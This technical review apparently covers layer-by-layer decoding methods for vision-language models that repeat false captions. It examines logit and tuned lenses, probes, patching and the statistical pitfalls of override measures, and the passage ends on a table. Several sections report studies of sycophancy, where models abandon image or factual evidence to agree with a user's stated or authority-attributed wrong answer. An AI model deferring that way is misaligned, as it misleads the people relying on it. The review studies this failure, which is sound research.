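# Layer-by-layer decoding of image-correct answers that vision-language models later override

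## False claims about an image and how a vision-language model answers

A vision-language model is a language model that takes image tokens as well as text tokens and answers in text. Besides an image and a question, the prompt often includes other text, such as a caption, a report, or the user's opinion of what the image shows, and that text is sometimes wrong. When a prompt contains a false claim, meaning a statement that the image contradicts, the model often repeats the claim in its answer. To find out why, researchers examine the model's intermediate layers, the stages of computation between prompt and answer, for signs that the right answer was present there before the wrong one displaced it.

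*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. The image shows a yellow banana next to brown donuts on a white plate. The caption in the prompt describes the banana as brown, and the question asks for its main colour. LLaVA-1.6, a small model with openly published weights, answers "brown". The answer the image supports, "yellow", is the image-consistent answer, and the wrong answer the false caption supports, "brown", is the claimed answer.

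Such errors are common. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write two captions for each of 5,969 questions about images, one accurate and the other nearly identical but with a single false statement. Qwen3-VL, the strongest of the five models they tested, answered 91.3% of the questions correctly with the accurate caption and 75.6% with the false one. LLaVA-1.6 fell from 54.9% to 42.4%.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, ran a stricter comparison. They chose images and conflicting text passages that their models could each handle alone with over 95% accuracy, then presented both together. When LLaVA-1.5-7B followed one of the two sources, it followed the image only 13.4% of the time. Most of the models favoured the text, though Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 somewhat favoured the image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language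 Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, likewise found that models differ in which source they favour.

### From the image to the first answer token

The models that Zhang and colleagues reviewed all have an image encoder, an alignment layer and a language model. The encoder computes vectors that describe patches of the image. The alignment layer converts them into image tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The caption and the question become text tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The language model receives the image and text tokens as one sequence and passes it through a stack of layers, around thirty in a model the size of LLaVA-1.6.

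Each layer adds something to what the model already holds for each token. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, a study of medical models, write the step as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Σᵢ headᵢ(l, t) + FFN(h(l−1, t))

The hidden state h(l, t) is the model's vector for token position t after layer l. The attention heads, numbered i, bring in information from other positions in the sequence, and the feed-forward network (FFN) transforms the information already at position t. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so it never deletes an earlier contribution outright, but it can add a vector that outweighs one. An answer could therefore be readable halfway through the model and no longer readable at the end.

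The model predicts the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the answer position. That position initially holds no information about the banana, so attention heads have to bring the colour there. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) traced the route by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. Image information moved into the question tokens in the lower-to-middle layers, then from those tokens to the answer position in the middle layers.

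*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. The results suggest that the route visual information takes through the model depends on the task. For questions about spatial relations, the last token received visual information from the text tokens. In another setting, patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer, and the image tokens carried the information throughout.

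After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the answer position and multiplies it by its output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If "brown" has the highest probability and the model always picks the most likely token, the answer begins with "brown". Researchers can also apply the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens.

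### Three kinds of conflict

The literature on these failures mixes three situations. In the first, the banana case, an image contradicts a caption. In the second, the user states the false belief ("I think the banana is brown"). Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes against the evidence to give an answer the user appears to hold. In the third, there is no false claim, but the image conflicts with an expectation the model learned in training. For example, the image shows a blue banana and the model answers "yellow" because its training has tied bananas to yellow.

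Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, note that researchers have mostly studied user assertions, counterfactual images and retrieved text separately. They group conflicts by source: image against text, image against learned expectation, and text against learned expectation. They then trained a classifier on the hidden states of models that reason at length before answering. Among tokens where a conflict was active, it identified 94.8% of the image–text conflicts and 80.7% of the image–expectation conflicts, so the two kinds apparently produce different hidden states. However, the scheme does not distinguish a caption from a user's belief, since both count as text.

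The two kinds of conflict also differ in how the answers develop across layers. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as blue bananas, and recorded the crossover layer, the first layer from which one of the two competing answers stably leads the other. In their seven smaller models, the image-consistent answer took its stable lead at an average of between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers. The captioned banana showed the opposite pattern, with "yellow" leading midway and "brown" overtaking it later. Averaging over both kinds of conflict would mix these opposite patterns. For the same reason, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), a study of images that violate common sense, distinguishes its evidence from work on explicit caption–image conflict.

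Whether captions and stated beliefs affect models differently is less clear. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that text-only models frequently shifted towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. They shifted more when the source was described as more reliable, and when a supposedly reliable source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. Findings about captions might therefore carry over to stated beliefs fairly well. But the experiments had no images, and they don't show how much of the agreement with a user is accommodation, where the model goes along with the user without really revising its answer.

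### Four accounts of a wrong answer

There are at least four ways for a model to arrive at "brown", and they predict different things about the intermediate layers.

The simplest explanation is that the model never encoded the banana's colour well enough to use it. In that case "yellow" should not lead at any layer, and the model should often get the colour wrong without the caption as well. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect information in hidden states, should recover the colour little better than chance. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call this account "perceptual blindness" and found evidence against it. Their probes recovered the colour from early layers with an AUC above 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), and did almost equally well whether or not the model answered from the image. Their evidence concerns learned expectations, though, and the result might differ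 for false captions.

A model can also encode a finding only partly. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that answered "no" when a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. The prompts contained no false claim. Probes on the failing models' hidden states still detected the condition above chance, but less well than probes on the models that answered correctly. Some of the signal was a shortcut, because many patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain visible in the image. When the researchers counted only drain-free cases as positives, the AUC for one model, Lingshu, fell from 0.786 to 0.598, although that subset held only 92 images.

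Li and colleagues tried to rule out poor encoding by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials with the accurate caption. But the accurate caption states the right answer, so a model that copied captions and ignored images would pass this filter. The image-only test of Zhang and colleagues is a better safeguard.

Li and colleagues favour the late override account, in which the image-consistent answer forms and leads at intermediate layers, and then the claimed answer overtakes it and leads at the output. They saw this in the banana case, where "yellow" ranked first midway through the model. If this account is right, the correct answer is already inside the model, and someone could recover it without retraining.

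A third possibility is early redirection, where the claim steers the model before any answer has formed. No answer would clearly lead at first, and the claimed answer would then be the first to rise, so the image-consistent answer would never lead. Without the claim, the same model would answer correctly, which separates this account from poor encoding.

The best evidence for early redirection comes from text-only models responding to users' stated beliefs. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice science questions that it could answer correctly, and added a user's wrong opinion. Under the logit lens, all four options stayed close to chance up to layer 16, after which the probability of the user's wrong option rose. Activation patching showed that the opinion was already affecting the outcome from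 about layer 12, so for those few layers it was present in a form that the lens cannot detect.

Behaviour alone does not distinguish late override from early redirection. Zhu and colleagues, for example, define "arbitration failure" as a case where a model favours the correct answer on a clean prompt and shifts towards the wrong one when misleading text is added. They describe such a model as having the correct answer and losing it to the text. But a model that the text misled from the start would also meet this definition, which only compares behaviour on two prompts.

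The last account is an unresolved mismatch, in which the model detects that image and text disagree but never determines what the image shows. A probe should then be able to tell matching image–text pairs from conflicting ones, but no image-consistent answer should take a clear lead at any layer. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) argue for this account in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*. They paired chest X-rays with reports that contradicted them and asked four models whether the image supported the report. No model ever answered that the image contradicted the report. A probe separated matching from conflicting pairs only weakly, with an AUC of about 0.65 at best.

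*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) describes a similar gap in omnimodal models, which handle additional kinds of input such as sound. Their hidden states carried a signal that the prompt was misleading, but their answers did not reflect it. When the researchers used that signal to raise the probability of rejecting the question, most of the models rejected more misleading prompts but did worse on ordinary ones. This tradeoff would be expected if the signal indicated only that something was wrong and carried no information about the right answer.

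More than one account may be true, and the same model may fit different accounts on different images. Which one applies matters for repair, because restoring an intermediate answer helps only if the model had formed one.

### The idea's origin in text-only models

The idea that a model might be right in its middle layers and wrong at the end predates this work on images. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested text-only models on classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Each prompt began with up to 40 worked examples, and in one condition every example had a wrong label. They then decoded the model's prediction after each layer with the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

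Accuracy with correct and with wrong examples was similar in the early layers and split at what they called "critical layers", which for the model GPT-J fell between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy with wrong examples declined. Reading GPT-J after 16 layers gave better results than running the whole model on all but one of the datasets. They called this "overthinking", a term from Kaya and colleagues' 2018 work on neural networks that do better when stopped early.

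The effect varied by model. Averaged over 14 datasets with wrong examples, switching off the late layers raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. GPT2-XL gained under three percentage points, and GPT-NeoX gained under one, which is within the margin of error. Even GPT-J stayed well below the 64.0% that the same shortened model reached with correct examples, so part of the harm from the wrong examples had already occurred by layer 16. The middle of the model was right more often than the end, but these averages over many prompts do not measure how many individual answers were right first and wrong later.

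Others have since applied the method to sycophancy, again in text. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used a prompt that attributed a wrong hint to a board-certified physician. The hinted answer permanently overtook the correct one at layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, layer 29 in Qwen3-8B and layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result is ambiguous because Chen and colleagues, using different questions, found that answers first become readable in that model at layer 17. The hint may have overridden a correct answer there, or it may have determined which answer appeared in the first place.

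## How an answer is read from an intermediate layer

Most studies of late override depend on the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer.

### The logit lens

Take h(l), the hidden state at the answer position after layer l. The lens normalises it, which rescales the vector to a standard size, then multiplies it by the output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and applies the softmax. Writing z for the logits:

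z = W · norm(h(l))

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An invented model with a three-token vocabulary ("yellow", "brown" and "the") and two-entry hidden states illustrates the arithmetic. The rows of its output matrix are (2, 0) for "yellow", (1, 2) for "brown" and (0, 1) for "the". After a middle layer, the hidden state is (7, 1). The model normalises this vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, which gives (1.4, 0.2). The logits are then 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.8 for "yellow" and 1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.8 for "brown". Later layers add (−6, 6) to the hidden state, making it (1, 7).

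| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (7, 1) | (1, 7) |
| After normalisation | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Logits: yellow, brown, the | 2.8, 1.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 3.0, 1.4 |
| Probabilities: yellow, brown, the | 69%, 26%, 5% | 6%, 78%, 16% |

If the caption claimed the banana was brown, this would be a late override. Researchers often summarise each layer with a log-ratio, the log of the image-consistent answer's probability divided by the claimed answer's. This equals the difference between the two logits, so here it falls from +1.0 in the middle layer to −2.6 in the final layer.

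The 69% needs careful interpretation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output as a function of any intermediate hidden state:

final logits = W · norm(h(l) + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens sets the additions from later layers to zero, so it gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped after layer l. This answer can be meaningless because the model never stops there, and its earlier layers were trained together with the later ones.

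In GPT-2, where nostalgebraist first tried the method, the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. The method worked less well on other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token repeated. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

They also found that the logit lens is biased, meaning it systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. To measure this, they averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages at each layer with those at the output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By comparison, the same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

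A biased lens can by itself make the decoded answer shift from one word to another, which could be mistaken for an override. If readings at layer 16 overrate "yellow" on every prompt, the decoded answer will tend to move away from "yellow" in later layers, whatever the caption says. Halawi and colleagues used one possible correction in their text-only work. On tasks with two labels, they counted the correct label as the model's prediction when its probability was higher than that label's median probability over the dataset. Reading the same two words on images where neither colour appears would be another way to expose the bias.

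### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix these problems. It adjusts the hidden state before the logit lens reads it:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l). The vector stands in for what the remaining layers usually add. If those layers add roughly the same thing on every prompt, the output matrix depends on that addition, and a reading that omits it will be wrong in the same way each time.

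The matrix A(l) corrects for a different problem, that layers can store the same information in different forms. Suppose an early layer of the invented model stored evidence for "yellow" in the second entry of its hidden state and evidence for "brown" in the first. A hidden state of (1, 7) at that layer would then mean "yellow", but the logit lens would decode it as "brown" with 78% probability. A matrix that swaps the two entries turns it into (7, 1), which the lens decodes as "yellow".

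Layers further from the output tend to need more correction, which is why the tuned lens has its biggest advantage in early layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states in Pythia 12B grew steadily more different with distance between layers. An adjustment learned for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss, and the loss grew as the layers' statistics diverged (rank correlation −0.78). In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at depths where the logit lens gave none.

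To train the lens, researchers freeze the model and adjust only A and b, so that the reading at each layer comes as close as possible to the model's final output on the same text. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the model's final distribution and Q for the lens's reading, it is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Belrose and colleagues initialized each matrix to the identity, so that training began from the ordinary logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training does not use the correct answers to questions, so, as they point out, it does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model has not learned.

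The same training target is a problem for studying overrides because the loss rewards the lens for matching the model's final answer, whatever the current layer favours. In the invented example, the middle layer's 69% for "yellow" counts as an error, with a divergence of about 0.91 from the final output (using natural logs), and training on such cases would push the reading towards "brown". If the hidden state already holds some trace of the caption's wording, the matrix could map that trace directly to "brown". The lens would then show the override before it happens in the model, or might never show "yellow" as the leading answer.

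A tuned lens's bias toward the final answer depends on its training text. A and b are the same for every prompt, so they can't memorise individual outcomes, and ordinary text contains few captions that contradict a picture. However, ordinary text often repeats earlier words, so a lens could plausibly learn that a word's presence in the prompt predicts its appearance in the output. Because the error would mostly favour the final answer, an image-consistent answer that leads in a tuned-lens reading is better evidence than the same lead in a logit-lens reading. The absence of such a lead in a tuned-lens reading proves less.

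The training text also matters because a lens only learns to handle the kinds of hidden state that text produces. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, trained tuned lenses on part of RedPajama, a large collection of general text, and used them to study sycophancy in text-only chat models. Using a lens trained on general text to study chat is probably safe. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on it. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, it was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output on general text, and not significantly worse on conversations.

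Image inputs are a bigger departure from a lens's training text. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, trained tuned lenses for three vision-language models on the Pile, another general text collection, and measured their quality on held-out text from it. That test does not cover hidden states that depend on a picture, which the study then used the lenses to read.

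### With or without the final normalisation

Halawi et al., Feng et al. and Nooralahzadeh et al. all include the final normalisation in their logit lens formula. Li et al., whose results are the main evidence for late override, follow earlier work on stopping models early to save computation, and give the formula as softmax(W · h), without the normalisation. That may be shorthand, and their code may well include the step, but the difference is large enough to matter.

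In the invented model, skipping the normalisation at the middle layer gives logits of 14, 9 and 1. The probability of "yellow" rises from 69% to over 99%, and the log-ratio from +1 to +5. Dividing a vector by a positive number scales all its logits in proportion, so the order of the tokens and the layer where "brown" overtakes "yellow" would stay the same, but the model would look far more certain of "yellow" than it was. Hidden states also tend to get longer as layers add to them, so the exaggeration would vary with depth. This would affect any measure based on how sharp or confident a reading is, and Li and colleagues use several of these.

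Normalisation can also change which answer is ahead, because real versions do more than divide. Most multiply each entry by a learned factor, and LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first. Suppose the invented model's learned factors are 1 and 4. The middle-layer vector then becomes (1.4, 0.8), the logits for "yellow" and "brown" are 2.8 and 3.0, and "brown" is narrowly ahead. A reading that skips normalisation still gives "yellow" at over 99%, so it shows an override even though "brown" was already ahead at the middle layer.

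A simple check of an implementation is that, with the normalisation in place, a logit-lens reading after the last layer has to match the model's output exactly. It would also take little compute to run the analysis of Li and colleagues with and without the normalisation and see whether the crossover appears in both.

### Which tokens count as the answer

The lens scores tokens, and a word such as "yellow" usually corresponds to several. "yellow", "Yellow" and "yellow" with a space before it are typically separate tokens. Fedzechkina and colleagues counted roughly 10 to 13 tokens that were variants of "yes" and "no".

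Suppose a layer gives 20% to "Yellow", 15% to "yellow", 10% to the version with a space, and 30% to "Brown". "Brown" leads if a researcher compares only the capitalised words, or takes the highest-scoring form of each word, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do with six forms of each answer. Adding up the forms puts "yellow" ahead with 45%. Neither the sum nor the maximum is obviously the right measure. The sum is closer to the chance that the model's answer begins with a given word, while the maximum is less sensitive to how many forms a researcher lists.

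Longer answers are harder to read because a word may take several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, an interface that lets non-experts run the logit lens, note that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B. The lens reads only the next token, so it shows only the first piece of such a word. In a workshop they held for philosophy students, one participant gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A short fragment like "co" may begin many words, and a reading at the first token cannot distinguish two competing answers that begin with the same one.

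*Same Attention, Different Truths*, a study of objects that models mention although they are not in the picture, handles fragments by building a set of similar words for each object and accepting any decoded token in the set. This finds more matches but requires choosing a similarity threshold. Yes/no questions and questions with one-word answers, such as colours, mostly avoid the problem of fragments, though some models are strongly biased towards "yes".

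The softmax can run over the whole vocabulary or over the competing answers alone. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tracks the probabilities of four answer options through the layers, and all of them start near 0.25. The softmax most likely covered only those four options, because these values would be unlikely with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The wrong options were longer than the correct one, but the prompts contained no false claim. In the 144 cases where length misled the model, layers 20 to 28 raised the probability of each long option to 0.31 and lowered that of the correct one to 0.10. The early value of 0.25 for the correct answer means only that no option had an advantage yet.

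Restricting the softmax to the candidates can hide that both answers are improbable. Suppose the logits are 2 for "yellow", 1 for "brown" and 9 for "the". The probability of "yellow" is about 0.09% over the whole vocabulary, but 73% between the two colours alone. The log-ratio is +1 in both cases, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels out. The log-ratio can therefore be positive at an early layer even when every colour has a low probability.

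This happens in practice, even at the output. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the logits of two candidate colours, one matching the image and one matching the model's learned expectation. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the image's colour led at the final layer by only 0.6 to 1.0 logits, and its token ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary, so the model's most likely first token was something else, perhaps "The". In LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, the token for the image's colour ranked second or third and led by 3.2 to 5.7 logits, which is much easier to interpret as an answer the model was about to give. Reporting each answer's rank in the full vocabulary next to the log-ratio would show this difference.

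### Which position to read

Studies of overrides normally apply a lens at the answer position. A lens works equally well at any other position, but at an image token it gives words associated with one patch of the picture, as the model has processed it up to that layer.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* uses this second kind of reading, with prompts that made no false claims. When the model mentioned an object, the researchers found the image regions receiving the most attention and decoded them with the logit lens. The decoded words generally matched the model's word when the object was in the picture, but often didn't when it was absent. In one picture, the model mentioned a bicycle while attending to a region that decoded as "truck" or "motor". In another, it mentioned a microwave while attending to a region that decoded as "vent". Attention to the image was about the same for real and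 invented objects, so the decoded words were more useful than the amount of attention for telling them apart.

The effect of an intervention also depends on which token positions it changes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran their models on the recoloured pictures and, at the layers their crossover analysis had identified, replaced hidden states with those from runs on the ordinary pictures. Replacing only the last token's hidden state flipped the answer from the image's colour to the expected one in 0–1% of cases. Replacing the hidden states of the whole sequence flipped it in 60–84%, and the image tokens accounted for almost all of that effect. So at those layers, the leading colour can already be decoded at the answer position, but most of the information that determines the final answer is still at the image tokens, where later layers can read it. These pictures conflicted with a learned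 expectation, and a false caption might spread its influence across positions differently.

In 2026, an independent researcher applied the Jacobian lens, a recent method from Anthropic, to LLaVA-1.5-7B in a small experiment that shows how far readings at two positions can disagree. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens accounts for what later layers do to a hidden state. It estimates how a small change in a layer's hidden state would change the words the model produces now or later, averages this effect over many inputs, and uses the average to convert hidden states into scores for words.

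The researcher showed the model 39 images without a certain object and asked whether the object was there, for example "Is there a lamp in this image?" The model answered "yes" all 39 times, and it also answered "yes" every time the object was present. The prompt suggested the object without claiming it was there, so it put less pressure on the model than a false caption would.

At the image tokens, the lens ranked words for objects in the picture highest, with a median rank of about 16 out of 32,000 tokens. The median was about 111 for the absent object named in the question and 430 for absent objects that the question did not mention. The ordinary logit lens produced the same ordering, with medians of about 11, 282 and 3,142, so the result does not depend on the newer method. When asked to choose between the absent object and a real one ("a lamp or a dog?"), the model was right 75 times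 out of 78 by exact match.

The answer position showed no sign of that knowledge. The preference for "yes" over "no" began climbing around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20, and the curves for present and absent objects were almost the same. The image-consistent answer, "no", was never ahead. Someone reading only the image tokens might conclude that the model had the right answer and lost it, but a reading of the answer position doesn't show that answer forming and then being overridden.

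The difference between ranks 111 and 430 shows that the question altered the readings at the image tokens. Naming an object made its word easier to decode there, whether or not the object was in the picture. This was possible because the question came before the image. In a model that processes text strictly from left to right, a position can draw only on earlier positions. If the image comes first, a caption after it cannot affect the image tokens at any layer, so readings taken there will be identical for true and false captions. Such readings could show that the model had registered a yellow banana, but could not show an override.

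The experiment covered one model and 13 kinds of object, which is too few to say how general the ranks are. It also tested whether the decoded directions affect the model's output. Swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" at the input positions made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping the directions for two words unrelated to the image had no effect.

### What a lens shows and what a probe can find

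Linear probes can also read an answer from a hidden state, but researchers have to decide in advance which property to train them on, such as the banana's colour. According to a course chapter from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, each probe needs its own labels, and its results may not reflect how the model does its original task. The logit lens needs no labels because it uses the model's own vocabulary and output matrix.

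Success with a probe is therefore a weaker finding than success with the logit lens. It shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form that a trained classifier can pick out. The logit lens shows "yellow" only if the hidden state is already close to something the model would convert into that word. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' study of learned expectations, probes could recover the image's colour a tenth of the way through the layers, long before the corresponding word took a stable lead in the lens readings.

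Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much more a probe can find in a model's full hidden state than in its scores for "yes" and "no". They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Llama-3.2-11B computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" None of the prompts contained a false claim. They then trained probes to predict many features of each scene, including the number of other objects, which was irrelevant to the question. Some probes received the full hidden state at the position that produces the answer. Others received only the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" words at every layer, or only the model's final logits for "yes" and "no".

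The table gives the probes' average error in the number of other objects. The baseline error was 2.00.

| Model | Hidden state, best layer | Tuned lens, all forms of yes and no | Tuned lens, one "yes" and one "no" | Final logits, one "yes" and one "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 1.78 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 1.78 |

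The full hidden state contained a good estimate of something the model had not been asked about. When a probe recovers a banana's yellow colour from a model that answers "brown", this might only mean that hidden states keep a lot of information about the image. It does not show that the model ever favoured "yellow" as its answer. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, probing measures whether information is available, and a separate test is needed to show that the model uses it.

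The tuned lens also kept much of this information, even in its scores for one "yes" and one "no" token. These scores kept much of the information about the colour of the object in the question too. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe identified the colour with 85% accuracy from the hidden state, 62% from the two-token tuned-lens scores and 14% from the two final logits, where chance was 12%. A series of lens readings is thus a compressed copy of the hidden states, and small changes in its "yes" and "no" scores can reflect image features unrelated to the answer. Probes did about as well with the same quantity of numbers from the final layer's top logits, so the lens has no special access to such features.

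A lens can also miss information that the model is using. Lincroft and colleagues warn that what a model relies on in later layers may never appear as a top-ranked token. In a text-only study of sycophancy, for example, Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion was already affecting the outcome about four layers before the logit lens showed anything. Conversely, a token can rank first at some layer and have little influence on what follows. Only an intervention such as activation patching can show whether the model uses the information the lens finds.

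Fedzechkina and colleagues also examined the tuned-lens readings directly, this time on photographs, some degraded with noise or blur. The probability of "yes" swung back and forth in the early and middle layers before settling, with more frequent swings on noisier images. Even under heavy noise, it often stayed high through the middle layers and dropped only near the output. This looks much like a late override, but the prompt contained no false claim to cause one. The model may have detected the object and then become less confident in it, or "yes" may have been a default that had little to do with the image.

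## How a series of layer readings becomes evidence of an override

Applying a lens to every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 probability distributions for each question, each covering tens of thousands of tokens. To decide whether the image-consistent answer led at an earlier layer but lost by the last, researchers reduce these distributions to a few measures. Li and colleagues, who studied false captions, define a full set of such measures.

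### Measuring a shift

The first measure is the log-ratio between the image-consistent answer and the claimed answer at each layer, which Li and colleagues call the Modal Dominance Ratio. It is positive when the model leans toward the image-consistent answer. Feng and colleagues track the same quantity in text-only models to see when a user's opinion prevails.

Early readings usually spread their probability over many tokens, and a ratio between two improbable words means little there. To find where predictions begin to settle, Li and colleagues use entropy:

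H(l) = −Σᵢ Pᵢ · log Pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The selected layer is the one where entropy drops most from the layer before. In the five models tested, this layer fell between 25% and 40% of the way through the network.

From that layer on, they look for the sharpest change between neighbouring layers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With M for the average of the two distributions, it is:

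JSD(l) = ½ · KL(P(l) ‖ M) + ½ · KL(P(l+1) ‖ M)

The JSD is zero when two layers give the same distribution and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The transition layer is the one with the highest JSD, so it is the last layer before the jump. The final step subtracts the average log-ratio over the layers before the transition from the average over the layers after it. A negative result means a shift towards the claimed answer.

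An invented five-layer model with a three-token vocabulary might give these readings for the captioned banana, using natural logs:

| Layer | yellow | brown | the | Log-ratio | Entropy | Drop in entropy | JSD with next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% | +0.15 | 1.10 | – | 0.002 |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.29 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 75% | 20% | 5% | +1.32 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
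| 4 | 70% | 25% | 5% | +1.03 | 0.75 | −0.06 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 10% | 85% | 5% | −2.14 | 0.52 | 0.23 | – |

Entropy drops most at layer 3, so the search for the transition starts there. The reading at layer 4 is nearly identical to the one at layer 3 but far from the one at layer 5, so layer 4 is the transition layer. The log-ratio averages +0.70 over layers 1 to 4 and is −2.14 at layer 5, a shift of −2.84.

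Li and colleagues describe the two averages as covering the layers before and after the transition, without specifying where the transition layer belongs. Counting layer 4 as "after" would shrink the shift to −1.14. In other cases, the choice could reverse the sign. With log-ratios of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3 and −0.5, the shift is −1.4 if layer 4 counts as "before" and +1.05 if it counts as "after".

The entropy rule has a weakness too, because a prediction can settle on something other than an answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which examines when models answer correctly rather than how they handle false claims, measured the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor at each layer. In LLaVA-1.5 the correct token had no clear lead through layer 16, but one emerged around layer 21 and peaked at layer 24. Li and colleagues' range of 25% to 40% would put the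 settling point in this 32-layer model at about layers 8 to 13. If both results hold, LLaVA-1.5's entropy falls well before its answer appears, and log-ratios from the layers in between may be mostly noise.

The transition layer alone does not show whether an override occurred. The JSD measures change across the whole vocabulary, so a jump from "the" to "yellow" counts as much as a jump from "yellow" to "brown". Li and colleagues found spikes at similar depths with true and false captions, so they turned to the direction of the shift.

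Comparing the same layer across two prompts, one with the claim and one without, isolates the claim's effect more directly than comparing neighbouring layers, which shows only where a prediction changes. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a text-only study of users' opinions, did this by computing the KL divergence between readings from a plain prompt and from one with the opinion added. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the divergence rose sharply only in the final layers and peaked around layer 23. The model's preference between the two answers had begun to shift earlier, around layer 19.

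### Why most failures shift towards the claim anyway

The direction of the shift is weaker evidence than it looks because of how researchers choose the failures. The argument here is this report's own, and the numbers are invented.

A failure is a question on which the model gave the claimed answer, so the log-ratio at the last layer is negative for essentially every failure. Even if the earlier layers had no preference, their log-ratios would scatter around zero, and the readings would still shift towards the claim by the last layer.

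Suppose the average log-ratio before the transition is pure noise, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the average after it is independent of the first and normally distributed around −2 with a standard deviation of 1. The change from before to after then has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12. The probability that this change is negative is Φ(2/1.12) ≈ Φ(1.79), or about 96%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. So about 96% of failures would "shift toward text" even though the image-consistent answer never formed in any of them.

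Changing only the early average gives the following:

| Average early log-ratio | Failures that shift towards the claim | Failures with a positive early log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (image-consistent answer leads) | 99.6% | 98% |
| 0 (no preference) | 96% | 50% |
| −0.5 (claimed answer slightly ahead) | 91% | 16% |
| −1 (claimed answer ahead) | 81% | 2% |

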